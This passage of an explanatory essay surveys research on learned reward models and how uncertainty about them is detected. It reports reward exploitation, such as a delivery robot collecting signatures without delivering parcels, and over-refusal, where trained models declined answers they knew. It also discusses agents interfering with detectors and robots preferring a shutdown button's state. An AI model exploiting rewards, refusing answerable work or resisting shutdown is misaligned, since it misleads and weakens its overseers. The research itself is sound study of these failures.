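Good evidence supports the reply. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each, and the agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The simulated robot Hopper learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a formula, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, choosing answers by the learned reward improved the answers to 128 test prompts, none of which had appeared in training.

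But a reward model can do well on typical new inputs and still fail on the inputs an optimiser selects. In the example with three answers, the reward model correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers, because few pairs contain the rare answer. An agent that maximises the same reward, however, gives the rare answer every time.

Generalisation is more reliable when the features that matter vary separately in the training examples, because the data then determine each feature's weight, not just the sum of the weights. It also helps to collect judgements throughout training. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward network using only comparisons from the start of training. The network learned only part of the reward, so the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

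Fresh comparisons could correct the parcel robot in the same way. Once the robot starts collecting signatures without delivering anything, the clips will include those visits. If judges then choose (1, 0) over (0, 0) half the time, w₁ has to be 0 and w₂ has to be 1. This works only if the judges can see that the parcel is missing. If they can't, because they watch through the doorbell camera, every new comparison will support the wrong score.

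## Detecting where a learned objective stops applying

A designer can read the domain of the parcel score u/d from its formula, which has a value whenever d ≥ 1. A reward model contains no such condition, so the designer has to estimate one. Most attempts add a second function that takes the same input and measures how well the training evidence supports the score. The designer then picks a cut-off and treats inputs with less support than that as outside the domain.

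### A written reward as evidence

The same idea applies to rewards that people write by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, but only in the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because her training map has none, but Rob later encounters it.

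Their method takes the written reward, the training map and a set of candidate true rewards, and returns a probability for each candidate. A candidate w gives each terrain a weight, and a route's reward is the sum of the weights of its squares. They assume that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behavior on the training map. Let φ̃ list how many squares of each terrain Rob crosses there, on average, when it follows the written reward. Then

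P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w·φ̃ is the score of that behavior under w, and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so scoring all behavior highly does not make a candidate more likely.

No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is 0 in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and each of its possible values stays as probable as before. Rob learns what Alice thinks of dirt and grass but nothing about lava, even if the reward function she wrote gives lava a weight of 0.

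Suppose the lava weight could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. A short route through one lava square scores 0.8 plus that weight, and a detour scores 0.5. The short route has the higher average, 0.8, so a planner that maximizes the average score goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the worst-value rule, which gives the short route −9.2, so Rob takes the detour.

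They tested this in simulation, on maps with 5% lava, and counted the runs in which Rob entered the lava. The method reliably kept Rob out when each terrain had its own sensor reading. It also helped when Rob had only raw measurements and no category for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The method considers rewards that are weighted sums, and a classifier's labels aren't a weighted sum of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the behavior and to tell how uncertain that reward was.

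The worst-value rule also needs a zero point. Suppose two candidates remain, one valuing option A at 5 and option B at 4, the other valuing A at 1 and B at 2. If B counts as zero under both, A is worth 1 or −1, so its worst value is −1 and Rob takes B. If A counts as zero instead, B's worst value is −1 and Rob takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting Rob's starting position to zero makes it stay put when it is very unsure, but using typical behavior on the training map as the zero point worked best in their tests. They expected the choice to depend on the situation.

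### Uncertainty in reward models

For a learned reward, the usual sign of trouble is disagreement. Designers train an **ensemble**, several reward models that differ in their random starting points or data, and compare their scores for the same answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining these scores from one formula:

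−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose three models all give a familiar answer 0.8, and give an odd answer 3, 3 and −3:

| Rule | Combined score of the odd answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (β very large) | 1 | odd |
| β = 10 | 0.58 | familiar |
| β = 1 | −1.91 | familiar |
| Lowest score (β near 0) | −3 | familiar |

Disagreement between reward models can also be spurious, because comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. One model may score two answers 3 and 2 while another scores them 103 and 102. Their scores differ by 100 on each answer, but both models rank the answers the same way.

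*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring pairs of answers. Its model takes a prompt and two answers, predicts the gap between their rewards, and returns an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. If the uncertainty is above a cut-off, the software sends the pair to a slower and stronger judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1. The judge picks an answer or declares a tie, which sets the gap to 0.

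They compared this with sending about as many pairs chosen at random. The first two rows below give the percentage of pairs in which the system picked the better answer, with a little over 40% of pairs going to the judge. The third gives the win rate, on a set of hard requests, of language models trained with each reward, with about 18% of pairs going to the judge:

| Test | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Every pair |
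|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Arena-Hard, after training | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 | not tested |

The uncertainty measure clearly identifies pairs that the reward model gets wrong, but the benefit after training is much smaller and less certain. In another run, sending 6% of pairs at random lowered the win rate to 26.5, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

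In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes one answer and returns a score and an interval. They set the intervals' width so that at least 90% would contain the true rating. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, the scores explained 54% of the variation in ratings for the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, compared with 36% for a random half. On a safety dataset, the figures were 98.5% and 85%.

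The 90% guarantee holds only if new answers come from the same source as the ones used to set the width of the intervals. Training changes the model's answers, so it undermines the guarantee. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

During training, Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's advantage by S/(S + N), where S estimates how much the answers in the group really differ and N is the noise that the answer's interval implies. An answer with a very wide interval gets a weight near 0. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group's average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The weight shrinks the padded answer's advantage almost to 0, but the formula still subtracts the average of 9, so the concise answer's advantage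 stays negative. Pan and colleagues mainly tested the reward model's predictions and left broader tests of training to future work.

### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did measure what happens after training. Their reward model first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, s, and training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help to predict people's choices. They then measure how far s lies from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

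D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

For a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The language model maximises r − γD, so an unusual answer needs a higher score r to offset its larger penalty γD.

They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers to requests for help. The table shows how often their method won and lost against models trained with other rewards. The remaining comparisons were ties:

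| Opponent's reward | Llama 2 7B: won, lost | Mistral 7B: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 59.8%, 10.9% | 80.9%, 7.8% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 50.9%, 13.6% | 47.5%, 16.2% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 45.5%, 16.7% | 61.9%, 14.3% |

Both ensembles were harder to beat than a single model. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble worked better than the other rule for Llama but worse for Mistral, so neither rule is a safe general choice.

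The distance penalty contributed little to these wins. On requests for help, the full method on Llama 2 won 28.2% of comparisons against the same method without the penalty and lost 24.2%. The penalty did more on requests that tested harmlessness, where the full method won 39.2% and lost 16.3%. Miao and colleagues found that the model kept exploiting the reward on those requests without the penalty.

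D also worked as a detector. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward lay far from the rest, and the share of outliers rose sharply late in training with a standard reward model. Outliers in the standard reward model's own internal features, however, didn't reliably indicate exploitation. GPT-4's labels covered known patterns, such as padding and excessive caution, so the experiment can't show how well D detects new ones.

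A designer can also check the training data before using a reward model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures how well a set of comparisons connects to the test inputs. With 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, this measure helped explain differences in accuracy that the size of the reward gaps did not.

### Ties and criteria that don't apply

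A designer can reduce the guesswork by letting judges decline to choose. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated videos, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. It adds a third outcome, with a parameter k above 1 that makes ties more likely. In a standard version of this model, with x and y for the exponentials of the two scores,

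P(A wins) = x/(x + ky), P(B wins) = y/(y + kx),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. With k = 5, the value that *Reward Lightning* uses, two equal scores give a tie two-thirds of the time, while a gap of 3 gives one 19% of the time. Training on ties therefore pulls the two scores together.

How much this helps depends on the ties. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to train models that predict an environment, compared leaving ties out with recording them as half a vote for each side. The differences were small, and neither method was consistently better. Ties are more useful when a designer builds them to correct a specific error. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes an answer that people preferred, changes only a feature that shouldn't matter, and labels the two versions a tie. It keeps only the pairs that the model still scores unequally, since the model would learn nothing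 from the others.

A tie means the scores should be equal, so it is the wrong label when a judge can't compare a legal career with a musical one, or when a criterion is about a drug and the answer recommends no drug.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave automated judges the option "Cannot assess / not applicable" for many criteria. One judge, a classifier called Jev, could return its verdict in two formats. In the first, it chose from a list that included this option, which made it a partial function. In the second, it returned an average over the ordered levels of quality and could not abstain, so it was a total function.

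Rao and Callison-Burch exclude abstentions when they compute a judge's accuracy, so a judge could raise its accuracy by abstaining on the hardest cases. They guard against this by comparing two judges only on the cases both scored.

### What detectors miss

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members score the input differently. If every member learned from videos in which a signature looked like a delivery, they will all give the same high score to a signature without a parcel.

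Judges from different companies share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language models on the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong. The models repeated Jev's error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. Xu and colleagues gained more on RM-Bench because DeepSeek-R1 was right on many pairs that their reward model got wrong.

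A vote among judges has the same weakness. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used four language models to check answers to factual questions. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones in every setting. One reason is that the two kinds can overlap. Suppose a doorbell video shows only a closed door in 30% of ordinary visits and in 80% of visits of some new kind. A detector that flags closed doors raises a false alarm on 30% of ordinary visits, and one that doesn't flag them misses 80% of the new ones. The paper also gives conditions under which detection can be learned, so the result doesn't rule out a good detector for a particular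 task.

An input can also look familiar even though its meaning has changed. In a second experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Rob has two terrain sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. Each reading is familiar, but the combination is new. Their method handles this case because a reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behavior in training, so both remain possible. The worst-value rule then sends Rob to a target that both sensors identify.

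A detector can't detect that a learned objective has stopped applying if the input it receives looks the same as before. Suppose a depot starts using its signature pad for returns as well as deliveries. A signed record looks exactly as it did before, but it may now mean that the customer sent the parcel back. If the detector receives only the record, the designer has to supply other information, such as the date on which the depot changed its procedure.

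### Asking a person

A robot that is unsure of its objective could ask someone. Researchers study this with **assistance games**, in which a person and a machine share one objective but only the person knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a version in which the robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

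Suppose the parcel robot finds a parcel with a smudged label and could take it to the most likely address. It assigns an 80% probability to the delivery being worth 2 and a 20% probability to it being worth −6. Delivering the parcel therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. A person who knows which value is correct would allow the delivery only if it is worth 2, so asking that person first has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

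If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.8 × 2(1 − e) − 0.2 × 6e = 1.6 − 2.8e,

which is better than acting when e is below 43%. If the robot is 99% sure that the delivery is good, it should ask only when e is below 3%. If it is certain, asking can't help and may hurt.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a perfectly rational person, but stays under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes only if the robot explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. A reward model that returns a single number doesn't represent this uncertainty.

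Benavoli and colleagues also prove that people look less rational than they are when they have to choose between incomparable options. Someone who can't rank two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow, which a robot will treat as error. If the robot estimates e from such answers, it may arrive at 50%. In the example above, it would then stop consulting people and act, even though they have no settled view on these questions. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that the robot's model of the person should allow for preferences that leave some options unranked.

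Whether the robot asks also depends on the probabilities it assigns. A robot that is wrongly certain what a signed record means has no reason to ask about it.

### "Undefined" still needs a value

A detector can replace a doubtful score with "undefined", but training still requires a number. A penalty of γD lowers the reward for unfamiliar answers. Pan and colleagues' weight instead moves the advantage of these answers toward 0, which treats them as average for the group. When most of the model's answers to a prompt are bad, being treated as average is an improvement, so the model can gain by writing something the reward model can't assess. Xu and colleagues pass doubtful pairs to another judge, and if that judge can't decide either, the gap defaults to 0.

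The value also determines how good the detector has to be. Suppose an honest answer earns a, an exploit that escapes detection earns h, and a flagged answer earns v. If the detector catches a share q of exploits, exploiting the reward earns qv + (1 − q)h on average. This is less than a only when

q > (h − a)/(h − v).

With a = 0.7 and h = 1, the detector has to catch more than 30% of exploits if v is 0, and more than 75% if v is 0.6. If v is 0.7 or higher, no detector is good enough. Training favors the exploits that the detector misses most often, so a detection rate measured before training is likely to be too high.

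A low v avoids this problem but gives the agent a reason to stay away from flagged inputs, and possibly to interfere with the detector. Ideally the agent would neither seek nor avoid them. Shutdown buttons raise the same difficulty. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a proof by Elliott Thornley that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer the button either pressed or unpressed, and will try to bring about the state it prefers. They propose a layered utility function that ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task.

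If a designer ranked plans by their chance of reaching an undefined input, lowest first, and used the score only to break ties, the score would hardly ever matter. Almost every plan has some chance of reaching such an input, and two plans rarely have exactly the same chance. A plan that scores 0.9 and has a 0.02% chance would lose to one that scores 0.1 and has a 0.01% chance.

### The cost of caution

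Most of a detector's alarms may be false. If 1% of inputs are outside the domain, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of flagged inputs are actually outside the domain. The detector can still be worth using if missing such an input is a hundred times as bad as stopping needlessly. But some flagged inputs are opportunities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious planner would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

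Caution can also extend far beyond doubtful cases. Yue and Vance trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. To teach the model to abstain, they had the judge accept only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. The judge gave Rome a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

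Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions that weren't in the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

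To confirm the cause, they took a more lenient judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 questions. The model refused to answer for 5% of the former capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted, compared with 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five strict judges didn't help because it also rejected most of the 12.

The usual statistics don't show this loss. Models trained with the strict judges refused about 25.5 questions they could have answered per 100, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Only a breakdown by type of question shows that the models trained with the strict judges stopped answering nearly a whole category. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training starts.

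Caution can be more selective than this. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the penalty for a wrong answer 25% above the break-even level, their model abstained on 11% of the arithmetic problems it had often failed and on 1% of the others.

Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded whichever answer at least 20 of them shared. If no answer reached 20, they rewarded only "I don't know". Over six combinations of model and dataset, this scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of training with the correct answers. Llama declined to name only 11% of the former capitals it knew. But agreement is unreliable when a model is confidently wrong. On one dataset, another model, Qwen, was right half the time only when 29 of its 32 samples agreed. With the cut-off at 20, Qwen learned to answer nearly everything and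 scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the correct answers.
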